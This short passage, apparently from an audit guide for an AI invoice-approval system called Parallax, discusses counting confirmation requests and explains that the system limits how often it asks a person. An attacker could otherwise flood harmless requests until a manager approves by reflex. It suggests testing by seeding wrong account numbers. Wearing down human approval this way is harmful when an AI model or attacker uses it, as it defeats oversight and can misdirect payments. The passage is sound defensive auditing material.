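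The last drawback to measure is how many confirmations the system requests per 100 invoices, and how many of those repeat a question the manager has already answered. *Parallax* limits how often its system can ask a person, because an attacker could send harmless requests until the person approves them by reflex. The auditor can test for this by adding a few requests that have wrong account numbers to an ordinary day's approvals and counting how many the manager catches.
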